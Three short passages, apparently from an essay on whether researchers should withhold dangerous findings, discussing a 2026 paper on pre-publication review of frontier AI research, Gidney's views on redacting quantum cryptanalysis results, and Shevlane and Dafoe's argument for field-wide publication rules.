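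*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers much stricter measures for a world in which governments have agreed to limit AI research. High-risk organisations would submit their results to an authority before publication. The paper cites American precedents, including a 1951 law that lets the government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security.

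Gidney, whose team tried a careful redaction, now says "We should just publish openly." In the quantum case, Gidney thinks withholding details had negligible benefits and many drawbacks. That judgement depends partly on how easily others could work out the missing details, and on defenders already having an alternative to switch to. It is weaker evidence about a danger with no known defence, where even a two-month delay could be valuable.

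Much of the disagreement is about whether to withhold something that others will probably publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set that possibility aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is a good answer to someone who publishes only because a rival might. But a field-wide rule strict enough to protect Google's circuits would also have covered the team's earlier paper on a different algorithm. A reviewer would have needed to recognize that a technique in that paper could reduce the resources needed to attack cryptography, and then decide whether to hold back useful research.
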